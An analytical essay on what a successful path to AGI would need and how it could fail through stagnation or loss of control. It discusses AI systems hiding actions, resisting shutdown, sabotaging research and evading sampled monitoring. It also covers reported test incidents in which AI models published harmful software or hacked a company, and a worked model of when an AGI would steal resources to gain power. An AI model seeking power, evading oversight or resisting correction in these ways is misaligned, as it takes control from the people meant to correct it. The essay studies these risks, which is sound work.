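# What a successful path to artificial general intelligence would require, and whether any proposal avoids both stagnation and loss of control

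## What success, stagnation and loss of control mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that capable humans can do. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. People have written more about how building such systems could end badly than about what a good outcome would be. A good outcome has to avoid both loss of control and stagnation. Loss of control means that humans lose control of the systems they build and cannot regain it. Stagnation means that humans permanently fail to gain most of the good that advanced technology could bring, such as cures for diseases and an end to poverty. Trying to avoid stagnation raises the risk of losing control, because gaining those benefits means building and using the systems that might escape control.

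As of December 2026, no publicly available system fits the definition of AGI, though the best ones meet much of it. The strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for governments by an international group of experts, described AI systems that reliably failed at longer tasks, a description that is already out of date.

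Much of the argument about AGI concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or humanity intend. This is hard because developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing its goals into it directly, and it may learn something other than what they meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI system trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. Feedback can also reward the wrong thing. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, but no better at being right. The definition of alignment also leaves open whose intentions count. A system that faithfully follows its designers would help them do harm if they wanted to, while one that serves humanity might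 have to refuse them. For this reason many writers also care about a narrower property, corrigibility. A corrigible system is willing to let its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down, whatever else it is trying to do.

Another distinction is between oracles, which only answer questions and leave action to people, and agents, which carry out plans through their own actions in the world. An oracle asked for a treatment for a disease would describe a promising compound and a way to test it, and a human team would decide whether to go ahead. An agent with the same knowledge might order the materials, hire a laboratory, run the trial and change the plan if the results were disappointing. An unconstrained AGI is an agent that can act widely and that no person or institution can reliably stop or correct. Releasing an AGI as an open-weight model is one way to make it unconstrained, because anyone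 can download its parameters and the developer cannot undo the release.

### Two standards for success

A success path is a lasting good end state together with a credible account of how to reach it. This is close to what Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, calls a "theory of victory", a phrase from military strategy. The group sets conditions on both the end state and the route to it.

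The end state has to be secure for a very long time, because even a small risk of catastrophe makes catastrophe nearly certain eventually if the risk never goes away. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*, and the expected wait before a catastrophe is 1/*p* years. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected wait of several hundred or several thousand years. If it is 1,000 years, *p* is 0.1%, which leaves a chance of nearly 10% of catastrophe in any given century and about 63% over the millennium. This standard is less demanding than the word "secure" suggests, and it makes sense mainly as a way to give people time to plan carefully and reduce the risk further. Even so, the group thinks today's arrangements for nuclear weapons fall short of it, since deterrence works only as long as the nuclear powers behave more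 or less rationally.

The end state must be secure, but it must also keep humanity's options open, because a tyranny might be very secure. Keeping options open means avoiding lock-in, which is an arrangement of power or values that nobody can change, even if it proves mistaken.

The route must be plausible and tell people what to do. Convergence Analysis gives examples that fail these requirements. Persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop at once is not plausible, and hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier halts progress doesn't tell anyone what to do. The theory should also work across different futures, because nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how hard alignment will be. In practice this probably means a set of conditional plans, such as one end state and strategy if alignment proves easy and another if it doesn't.

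Convergence Analysis deliberately leaves benefits out of these conditions, since its end states only preserve the chance of a flourishing future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes benefits in his standard. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he names two goals, Safety, which means avoiding a loss-of-control scenario, and Benefits, which means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.

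"Access" means that some humans have the necessary intellectual labour available and could use it well if they chose to. The goal is still met if they could use it to cure cancer but never do. "Main" allows for routes that yield roughly the same benefits without superintelligent agents, perhaps more slowly or at greater cost. Carlsmith mentions AI systems that are not agents, AI systems with narrow abilities, and forms of enhanced human thinking, including computer emulations of human brains.

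He calls an outcome that achieves both Safety and Benefits a "victory", and one that achieves Safety but gives up Benefits a "costly non-failure". He separately classifies what people did about superintelligent agents as solving the alignment problem, avoiding it, or handling it, which is an intermediate case. In all three, nobody has lost control.

| Outcome, following Carlsmith | Do people build superintelligent agents? | Can they safely draw on the agents' main useful abilities? | Do they gain access to the main benefits? |
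|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | Does not arise | Only if other means supply them |
| Handling the problem | Yes | No, or only for limited tasks | Only if other means supply them |
| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Avoiding the problem may well mean forgoing the benefits, but it doesn't have to. For example, a moratorium would ban developing AI beyond a stated level of capability. It would be part of a victory if weaker AI and better human science eventually cured most diseases anyway, and a costly non-failure if they did not. Carlsmith aims for victory but would accept the costly non-failure if necessary. However, some of the most valuable benefits a well-directed superintelligence could provide are what he calls transition benefits, such as help in making the next generation of AI safe and in getting rival developers to cooperate. People who give up the benefits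 of superintelligence therefore also give up some of their protection.

A successful path should meet both standards, because neither is sufficient alone. Carlsmith accepts that a totalitarian regime that used superintelligence mostly for bad ends could still satisfy Benefits, since somebody would have access. "Solving" the problem in his sense also doesn't have to last, and one developer might solve it too late, when a dangerous system was already loose elsewhere. Convergence Analysis's conditions would rule out both the regime and the late solution. But a ban that kept the world safe and its options open for a thousand years would meet those conditions, even if nobody gained much from advanced AI in that time.

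### Losing control

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it only as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A system that slipped out of a test environment for an afternoon might count under the European wording, but not under the report's. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer scale, from earlier work by Stix and colleagues, which grades events by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. A "deviation" scores low on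 both. "Bounded" loss of control is severe but people can end it, and "strict" loss of control, the kind a successful path has to rule out, is severe and persistent.

Loss of control could come about actively or passively. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require systems with the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The setting depends on human choices, such as whether to let a system reach the internet, move money or run something as important as a power grid. Uuk and colleagues add that alignment and control are distinct, since a misaligned system might remain under control if the safeguards around it were good enough.

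Passive loss of control happens when people rely on AI for more and more decisions, because they trust it or because their competitors do the same, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The AI doesn't have to resist human control, so an oracle could bring this about as well as an agent, if people stopped questioning its answers. There is some evidence of the habits that would lead to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These are small effects in individuals, far short of a society being unable to take back its decisions from AI, but they suggest that keeping a human formally in charge is a weaker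 safeguard than it seems.

A handover is a deliberate transfer of final authority over some decisions from humans to AI systems, and definitions differ on whether it counts as a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control when there is no clear path to regaining it, and notes that humans could also cause a loss of control by deciding to release highly agentic systems. Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers. He defines the failure as "rogue" AIs ending up as the dominant actors on the planet, where a rogue AI is one that seeks power in ways that neither its designer nor its user intended. His definition therefore excludes cases where an AI that nobody controls holds power but has not gone rogue. A plan that ends in an irreversible handover could succeed completely by his definition, while on a broader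 one it would end in the failure it was supposed to prevent. His definition seems more useful for judging such plans on their merits, but it depends heavily on knowing that the AI is not rogue. Carlsmith notes that power people grant voluntarily makes later rogue behaviour more effective. For example, an AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work will find that security easier to sabotage.

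Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of the relevant abilities and tendencies, including deception and self-preservation, and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the probability is low. Most of the studies used artificial settings, and the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

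### Three kinds of stagnation

Stagnation is a lasting failure to gain most of the benefits that advanced technology could bring. Writers describe at least three kinds of stagnation, though not always by that name, and a proposal that guards against one may do nothing about another.

The mildest case is delay. If AGI arrives safely thirty years later than it might have, people who would have benefited in the meantime lose a great deal, some of them their lives, but humanity still gets AGI. On the definition above, delay becomes stagnation only if it becomes permanent, for example because the institution that enforces a pause never finds a reason to end it.

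The second is losing the benefits for good. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as one that ends intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically destroys its potential, and he divided such catastrophes into four classes. One is human extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In "flawed realisation", it reaches maturity in a dismally and irreversibly defective form. In "subsequent ruination", it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

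Classing permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe is contentious, because it puts a peaceful world that stays forever at roughly today's level of technology in the same category as extinction. Whether one accepts this depends on how much weight one gives to good things that could have existed but never will. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive and their children may find such a world only disappointing. A permanent ban on AGI also might not lead to stagnation. If Carlsmith's alternative routes work, technology could keep advancing without AGI, though perhaps much more slowly.

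Thirdly, a mediocre order could become locked in. The technology may work very well, but some government, company or fixed set of values determines how people use it, and nobody can change that. Such a world might be comfortable and safe but still fall far short of what people would have chosen with more time to think. The worst versions overlap with Bostrom's flawed realisation, while the milder ones are harder to classify and probably harder to notice. Successful alignment could even make this kind of lock-in more likely, since a system that reliably does what its owners want would help them stay in charge.

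### Four questions for every proposal

Proposals differ a good deal in what would be built. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sorts people's visions into AI that helps humans, AI that acts autonomously, enhanced human brains, and not building the technology. Others hope for a balance among many AI systems, or for a slowdown that governments negotiate. The same four questions apply to every proposal.

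- What prevents loss of control? The answer has to cover the passive kind as well as the active kind, and it has to hold for developers who never agreed to the plan.
- What prevents stagnation? A proposal that accepts a delay should explain what would bring the delay to an end, and one that creates a powerful authority should explain how people could later change it.
- Who holds power, both during the transition and after it? It could be a company, a government, a group of states, the public at large or the AI systems themselves, and the answer largely decides who could correct a mistake.
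- What must be true for it to work? Every proposal rests on assumptions about how hard alignment is, how quickly AI advances and how far rivals will cooperate, and some of these are much easier to check in advance than others.

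## The argument that a successful AGI needs both information and power to act

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people could not keep control of a very intelligent machine by restricting what it can do, an approach that those worried about loss of control have often hoped would work. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had suggested confining superhuman machines, physically or with built-in rules, and examining their results before using them.

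Vinge argued against physical confinement by imagining a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the jailers, and within a few of the prisoner's years it would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also argued that any rules strict enough to make the machine safe would make it clearly less able than "unfettered versions", so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

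Vinge claims that rules that make a machine safer also make it less capable, and that somebody else will refuse to accept that loss. He does not estimate how large the loss would be, and a small one might not matter much. Later writers attribute it mainly to the time people need to understand, approve and carry out what a machine proposes.

### The argument step by step

These ideas support a more general argument that an AGI needs both information and power to deliver most of what people hope for. Information here means what the system knows, can find out and can work out. Power means the range of actions it can take, whether through software, machines, money or people who follow its instructions. No single text seems to state the whole argument, so what follows is a reconstruction.

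1. A successful path gives people access to the main benefits of advanced AI.
2. An AGI with power but little information acts blindly and can't reliably produce those benefits.
3. An AGI with information but little power depends on people to check its proposals and carry them out, so the benefits arrive only as fast as people can work.
4. This bottleneck is so costly that it either forfeits most of the benefits or lets less restricted systems win.
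5. Once an AGI has both extensive information and extensive power, people may be unable to take the power back.

If the first four premises are true, an AGI that delivers the main benefits will have both information and power. If the fifth is also true, avoiding stagnation means building an AGI that people might not be able to stop if it went wrong. It might not go wrong, but people would be relying on its good behaviour rather than on their own ability to correct it.

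Premise 1 is Carlsmith's Benefits goal. Premises 3 and 4 combine Vinge's claim with later work by Gwern, an independent researcher who writes about AI. Control theory supports premise 2, and premise 5 comes from accounts of how AI systems differ from human workers. The closest published text to this argument is probably *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) by Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer. Luuk agrees that large effects on the world usually require knowledge and control together, but concludes that people should restrict both. He focuses on preventing a sudden catastrophe, so he says less about the downsides of the restrictions.

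### Power without information

Luuk represents a system's impact as *IKC* + *KC* + *C*, where *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge and *C* is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Control is the set of actions the system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. If *C* is 0, the total is 0, however intelligent the system is. If all three are 1, the total is 3. If *C* is 1 and the others are 0, the total is 1, reflecting the idea that a system with great power can have large effects without understanding anything. Luuk's example is a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm while knowing little about economics or public health.

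Luuk offers the formula as a way to keep track of the different routes to impact, not as a measured law. It counts both harm and benefit as impact. Someone who made a large change to a hospital or a power grid without understanding it would usually make it worse, so premise 2 needs only the claim that power without information rarely does good.

A theorem about physical systems makes part of this precise. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compared controllers that observe a system before acting with controllers that don't. They measured success by how much a controller reduces the system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state, in bits. Their result is

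Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

where Δ*H*(closed) is the reduction that an observing controller can achieve, Δ*H*(open) is the most that a blind one can achieve, and *I*(*X*;*C*) is the information the controller gains about the state *X*. (Here *I* and *C* don't have the meanings that Luuk gives them.) Each bit of information therefore buys at most one extra bit of control.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. The controller can't make the outcome any more certain without looking, but looking gives it one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the switch always ends up off. A controller that could force the switch off wouldn't need to look, and the theorem's term for blind control covers this case. Premise 2 is therefore strongest where the right action depends on circumstances, as it does in most of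 medicine and engineering. The theorem doesn't address whether the final state is good for anyone, so it supports the premise only by analogy.

### Advice or action

Most of the debate has been about the opposite case, information without power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three kinds of system by how much they do on their own. Besides oracles, he described genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and sovereigns, which act on an open-ended mandate without waiting for commands. A genie told to deal with malaria might make and distribute a vaccine and then stop. A sovereign with a mandate to improve human health might decide on its own to tackle malaria, then go on to another disease.

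Oracles give people the most opportunities to refuse, and some of their answers are easy to check. But Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several problems Bostrom saw with them. An oracle's answers might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or the oracle might find ways to change the world so that it became easier to predict. Even a safe oracle could help someone with bad intentions. Bostrom also thought the three kinds differ less in what they could eventually make possible than in how people would try to control them. People could, for example, ask an oracle how to build a genie. An oracle might therefore still lead to the main benefits, but people would have to do much of the work themselves or build something more powerful to do it.

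Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in the early 2010s that AGI could work as a tool rather than an agent. Either would calculate which action best achieves some aim, but a tool would show the result to a person, while an agent would take the action itself. A navigation app is a tool because it scores possible routes and the user does the driving. Karnofsky thought developers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they could choose the safer version.

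Gwern's first objection, an economic one, is that people generally want results rather than advice, and that keeping a person in the loop costs more as AI improves. Chess is an example. In 1993 Vinge recommended letting teams of people and computers enter tournaments, hoping they would play better than either could alone. According to Gwern, they did for a while, but from about 2007 wins increasingly came from mistakes by the opposing humans, such as clicking on the wrong square, and the human contribution shrank mostly to preparing opening moves.

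Gwern's second objection is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent could also limit itself to giving advice whenever acting didn't help, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This seems right about the best possible systems, assuming the agent learns when not to act, but the argument doesn't show how large the gap is or whether developers could make the agent safe. Some computer scientists reply that tools and agents will specialise, with most of the intelligence coming from large models that learn to predict fixed data. That would weaken this objection but not the economic one.

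*Tools want to become agents* adds that if a user asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan will probably use the tool itself, because it is the user's most capable resource. Accurate advice would then often be to turn the tool into an agent. The user could decline, but would know that a better plan was available.

Commercial practice mostly fits Gwern's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because customers want it. This is good evidence that people will build agents, but weaker evidence that a successful path requires them, since customers may also want things that make the world less safe.

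The best available estimate of the economic gap comes from a model by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI can replace workers and researchers, and developers can copy it as needed. Between 2025 and 2045, Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). By 2045 it was between three and four times as large on average. An extra 3.8 points a year would only about double an economy over 20 years, so a few simulations with explosive growth probably account for much of the average difference in size.

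Sytsma acknowledges that the model partly assumes its conclusion, because it defines Tool World as an economy in which the number of people limits growth. The model also assumes that developers have already solved alignment in Agent World. Tool World still grew faster in about 2% of simulations, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Partial automation brought much smaller gains, which may be the more useful finding. The biggest advantages, 25 percentage points or more by 2045, appeared only when AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce.

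### How much human involvement costs

Amdahl's law helps to explain why partial automation gains so little. It comes from computing, where it describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be speeded up. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work on a project, measured by the time the work used to take, and does it *N* times faster. People do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

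*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If the AI takes no time, the speedup is 1/(1 − *p*), the most that automation can achieve. Gwern's example is an automated trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision. Even an infinitely fast algorithm would only double the system's speed.

| Share of the work automated | Greatest possible speed-up | Human time left in a project of 1,000 working days |
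|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 500 days |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 days |
| 97% | 33 times | 30 days |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 days |

A 30-fold speed-up requires *p* to be at least 96.7%. In a project that used to take 1,000 working days, about four years, people would have 33 days for everything they still did, including setting goals, reviewing results and correcting mistakes. If the AI worked 100 times faster than people instead of instantly, those 33 days would fall to 24.

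More reviewers would help, because several people can check different results at once. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of results that need review, *L* is the time a proper review takes, and *C* is the total time reviewers have. If one person spent four hours on each result and results began to arrive 30 times as fast, keeping up would require either hiring 29 more reviewers or cutting each review to eight minutes. When promotions reduced the time patent examiners had for each application, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted weaker ones.

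Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort will stay proportional to the size of a project even as AI improves. In Liang's model, a project consists of many small decisions, and in a fixed share of them the AI can't predict what the person wants. People have to settle those decisions, check the work and correct errors. In simulations where that share was 30%, a more capable AI that could fix many of its own mistakes cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the project still doubled the effort. As Liang says, this proportionality follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Those assumptions fail in some important cases. For example, computers can check proofs and test software, which greatly reduces the need for human checking. An AI that learned a person's intentions during the task would also need less instruction over time.

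Experiments are also a bottleneck, which is a serious problem for premise 4. Clinical trials take years, partly because researchers must wait to see what happens to patients. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up 10% of a project's original time, human review takes up 3%, and AI does everything else instantly. The project could then run at most 7.7 times faster with review and 10 times faster without it, so removing review would increase its speed by about 30%. In pure mathematics, where there are no experiments to wait for, the same 3% could limit the speed-up to 33 times, and removing it could allow a far larger one. The human bottleneck therefore matters most in mathematics, software and AI research, and less in medicine, which would provide many of the benefits people most want.

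Luuk's simulations show both effects. They compared a very intelligent searcher with an ordinary one, each testing hypotheses to improve its abilities. When tests were quick and no step needed approval, the intelligent searcher finished 8.6 times sooner. When ten of the steps required slow authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times, because it wasted so little time elsewhere that waiting took up most of its total time. When each test took 100 times as long, even a perfect searcher needed about 95 times as long to finish. Luuk counts the delays from authorisation as a safety benefit, but if the searcher were looking for cures, those delays would harm patients.

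Another reply to premise 4 is that people don't need to approve every action. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, suggests that someone could ask an AI to plan a cure for cancer, check the plan, and then tell the AI to carry it out if it seemed safe. Herd sees no real competitive advantage in full autonomy if people are involved only at key points in big plans. Simple arithmetic supports this view, since two five-day reviews would take up 1% of a 1,000-day project, which still allows a speed-up of almost 100 times.

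This is a good reply, but it gives the AI a lot of power between reviews. It also requires people to understand a plan well enough to notice its flaws, and it requires the AI to keep to the plan once it is approved. If each step goes right 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. In Liang's model, keeping the chance of success between checks above 80% would mean checking such a system every 22 steps, or every 223 steps if each step went right 99.9% of the time. Rare approvals may therefore be fine for a reliable system, but people would have to know that it was reliable.

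Current practice is some way from Herd's proposal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often can't keep up with an agent while also pursuing their own goals, granting permissions and trying to foresee the consequences. More frequent approvals could make this worse. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends pausing only where human judgement makes a real difference, since reviewers do worse when requests are too frequent or too rushed.

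People could also check a random sample of actions, which wouldn't slow the AI down if they did it afterwards. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay on visions of advanced AI, one commenter argued that adequately supervising just 1% of what a system does would rule out some kinds of failure. The chance of catching at least one of *n* separate acts of misbehaviour would be 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 63% for 100 actions and 95% for 300, so a system that regularly sabotaged research would probably be caught before long. For a single decisive act, such as copying itself to an outside computer, the chance is only 1%. Sampling also works only if reviewers can recognise misbehaviour.

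### Competition and the price of low autonomy

Even a small delay could ruin a careful developer's chances if less careful ones could use it to get ahead. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, compared five "success stories" that researchers seemed to have in mind. A Sovereign Singleton is an autonomous superintelligence that takes over the world and runs it according to human values. A Pivotal Tool performs one limited but decisive act, such as shutting down every dangerous AI project, and then waits for instructions. A Corrigible Contender follows its users' wishes while competing with other AGIs. In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, governments agree to limit AI, and people use fairly safe systems to cure diseases while researchers work out how to build a safe AGI. A leading developer could use a Research Assistant to extend its lead and prepare for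 one of the other stories.

| Success story | Autonomy | Difficulty of the safety problems | Reliance on humans being safe | Lead needed over competing AIs | Tolerates a loss of capability for safety | Needs strong global coordination | Only a few people have access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | High | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pivotal Tool | Low | Medium | High | High | Yes | No | Yes |
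| Corrigible Contender | Medium | High | High | None | No | No | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Low | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Some | No | Yes |

All three low-autonomy stories need something else to compensate. The Pivotal Tool needs a large lead over its rivals, and the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver needs strong global coordination. The Research Assistant needs only a small lead, but it's a step towards one of the other stories and doesn't produce a lasting good outcome by itself. This fits Vinge's view that restricted machines lose to unrestricted ones unless something protects them from competition.

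The table isn't strong evidence for that view, however. It contains only five stories, Wei Dai described some of the ratings as subjective, and commenters disputed a few of them. The Sovereign Singleton has high autonomy but still needs a large lead. The only story that needs neither a lead nor coordination is the Corrigible Contender, which has medium autonomy. Its developers can't give up any capability for safety, so an aligned AI would have to be almost as capable as an unaligned one. The table also doesn't show whether restricted AIs could stop unrestricted ones, which would change what each story needs.

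*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* accepts that oracles face a competitive disadvantage but denies that this is a special reason to reject them, since an agent that avoids large effects will also be less effective than one that doesn't. People will probably always be able to build something more powerful and less safe, so they need to solve the coordination problem at some point and might as well do it while the best systems are oracles. They could also ask an oracle how to build a better oracle or a safe agent. If this is right, premise 4 shows that every safe path needs protection from competition, which is a much broader conclusion than the claim that a successful AGI must have power.

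### Taking power back

According to Premise 5, people may be unable to withdraw power from an AGI that also has extensive information. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, published by AI Frontiers, describes several ways such a system would differ from a powerful human employee. Once one AI model learned a skill, people or the AI itself could make many copies that had the same skill. The copies could share what they learned by exchanging changes to their parameters, and they could think faster with more computing power. Dismissing one copy would therefore achieve little if others were still running.

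How hard a system is to stop also depends on how people use it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a range of autonomy, from tools that propose actions for a person to approve, through systems that handle defined subtasks, to systems that run continuously unless someone overrides them. Stopping a system is hardest at the upper end of this range, where people oversee it occasionally at most. If a hospital or a bank depended on such a system, switching it off could also do a lot of harm, and perhaps nobody would be willing to do it in time.

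The obvious reply is that power comes in degrees and people can limit it. They can limit it by domain, so that an AGI runs a drug laboratory but can't move money or change its own software, or by time, as with Bostrom's genie, which stops after each command. They can also make it revocable by having permissions expire unless someone renews them. Luuk recommends giving each system only the access it needs and requiring several people, or a physical key, to approve the most dangerous actions. These proposals mainly count against premise 5, but they also show that "extensive power" in the argument is too vague, since curing a disease may take a great deal of power over laboratories but none over armies.

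A system may be able to do more than its formal limits allow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system might have technical access beyond what anyone authorised, or might influence a person who has the authority it lacks. In a scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rules keep AGI inside special facilities, where it may communicate only with people who have consented. The AGI runs companies by having people do what it isn't allowed to do directly. Those companies do so much better than others that people gradually let the AGI decide almost everything without scrutiny. Nobody breaks the rules, but the result looks much like passive loss of control.

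The argument therefore doesn't show that a successful AGI must be unconstrained. It seems more defensible to say that some AI systems on a successful path will probably need extensive information and enough power to work for long periods without approval, at least in fields where experiments aren't the main delay. No single system needs power over everything, and people can keep the right to refuse at important points.

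Whether they could enforce that right depends partly on what Luuk calls the universal exploitability premise. The premise is that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that would let an attacker control its most important functions, and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk accepts that if this is true, limits on power will eventually fail and only alignment can keep people safe. He replies that a superintelligence would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before people responded. In his view, whether it could do this depends on how people built the particular system. He is least confident about purely digital systems, where an AI could gain control and use it before anyone noticed, and where removing human approval would also speed up the work most.

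## What can go wrong when an AGI is released without constraints

People who keep the right to refuse an AGI's actions can correct some of their mistakes, but they give up that right if they release it without constraints. The release could be deliberate, for example if a developer publishes a model's parameters, or accidental, for example if someone leaves a test system connected to the internet.

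### Why a release may be irreversible

An AGI would consist of parameters and the software that runs them, so it could run on any suitable hardware. To stop it after a release, people would have to find and delete every copy, because any copy they missed could make more. Suppose there are 1,000 copies on separate machines, and investigators have an independent 99.9% chance of finding and deleting each one. Their chance of deleting all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

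Software can also act before people notice what it is doing. In a 2026 security test, one of Anthropic's Claude models published a harmful software package on the open internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside computers ran it in that time. Anthropic took about seven months to discover a similar incident from January.

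A released AGI would need money to rent the computers it runs on, and it might earn that money through online work or steal it. If each copy earned enough in a month to pay for one more, one copy would become about 1,000 in ten months and a million in 20. Growth would probably slow well before that, because large models need specialised chips and the companies that rent them out could turn away suspicious customers. Refusing to rent chips may be the best way to stop an escaped system, but it would work only if most of those companies cooperate and can tell when a customer is an AI.

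When a developer publishes a model's parameters, people can copy them. A court could order websites to take the files down, but it couldn't reach the copies on private machines. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Testing before release therefore matters most for these open-weight models, but The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reported in August 2026 that the US government had told developers its planned voluntary safety tests wouldn't cover them.

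An irreversible release isn't necessarily a disaster. Nobody can recall today's open-weight models either, and people have adapted to them. The danger of releasing an AGI depends largely on what it would try to do.

### When an AGI would have reason to seek power

Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Many writers infer that an AGI would seek them whatever its goal was, an idea called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith thinks people often leave this idea too vague, since an AGI might have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. He sets out three groups of conditions, concerning agency, motivation and incentives, that an AI would have to meet before it sought power in the way people worry about.

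Suppose the owner of a small furniture company tells an AGI to grow the company over the next five years. This goal could lead to dangerous power-seeking, depending on how the AGI pursues it.

| Carlsmith's condition | The AGI meets it if | The AGI fails it if |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: it makes plans and acts on them | It compares strategies for growth and carries one out | It only answers customers' questions as they arrive |
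| Agency: it sticks to its plans | It works on the same strategy for months | It keeps dropping one strategy for another |
| Agency: it considers going rogue | Its search for strategies includes secretly taking over other firms' computers | That option never comes up |
| Motivation: it cares about outcomes | It aims at higher sales | It aims only to follow the company's procedures |
| Motivation: its time horizon is long enough | It has five years in which to gain power and use it | Its whole task is to write an advertisement in ten minutes |
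| Incentives: going rogue is its best option overall | It would probably succeed and has little objection to the methods | It would probably fail, or ordinary growth satisfies it |

Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want systems that can run a project or a business, which requires planning and caring about results. A system might also acquire a long time horizon by accident, for example by interpreting "harmlessness" to include harm in the distant future. But he thinks people could get a lot of useful work from systems that don't meet these conditions, because many valuable tasks are short.

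He is less sure about incentives. His framework compares an AI's best rogue option with its best alternative, and one way to write the comparison is that going rogue is better when

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

Here *p* is the chance that going rogue succeeds. *A* is the AI's ambition, or how much it values the power it would gain, and *I* is its inhibition, or how much it objects to what it would have to do to gain it. *F* is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and *S* is how satisfied it would be with the best alternative to going rogue.

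Suppose the furniture company's AGI values honest growth at 60 and growth with stolen computers and money at 100. Its objection to stealing subtracts 10 from the value of success, and failure has a value of −50. With an even chance of success, stealing has an expected value of 20, well below 60, so the AGI stays honest. It would steal only if its chance of success were above about 79%. If its objection to stealing were worth 45 instead of 10, it would stay honest even if it were certain to succeed.

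Releasing the AGI without constraints would change several of these numbers for the worse. The AGI's chance of success would rise because fewer people could stop it. It would lose less by failing if nobody could shut it down afterwards, and setting *F* to zero in the example lowers the threshold from 79% to 67%. It would also have more ways to gain power, so it could more easily find one it didn't object to.

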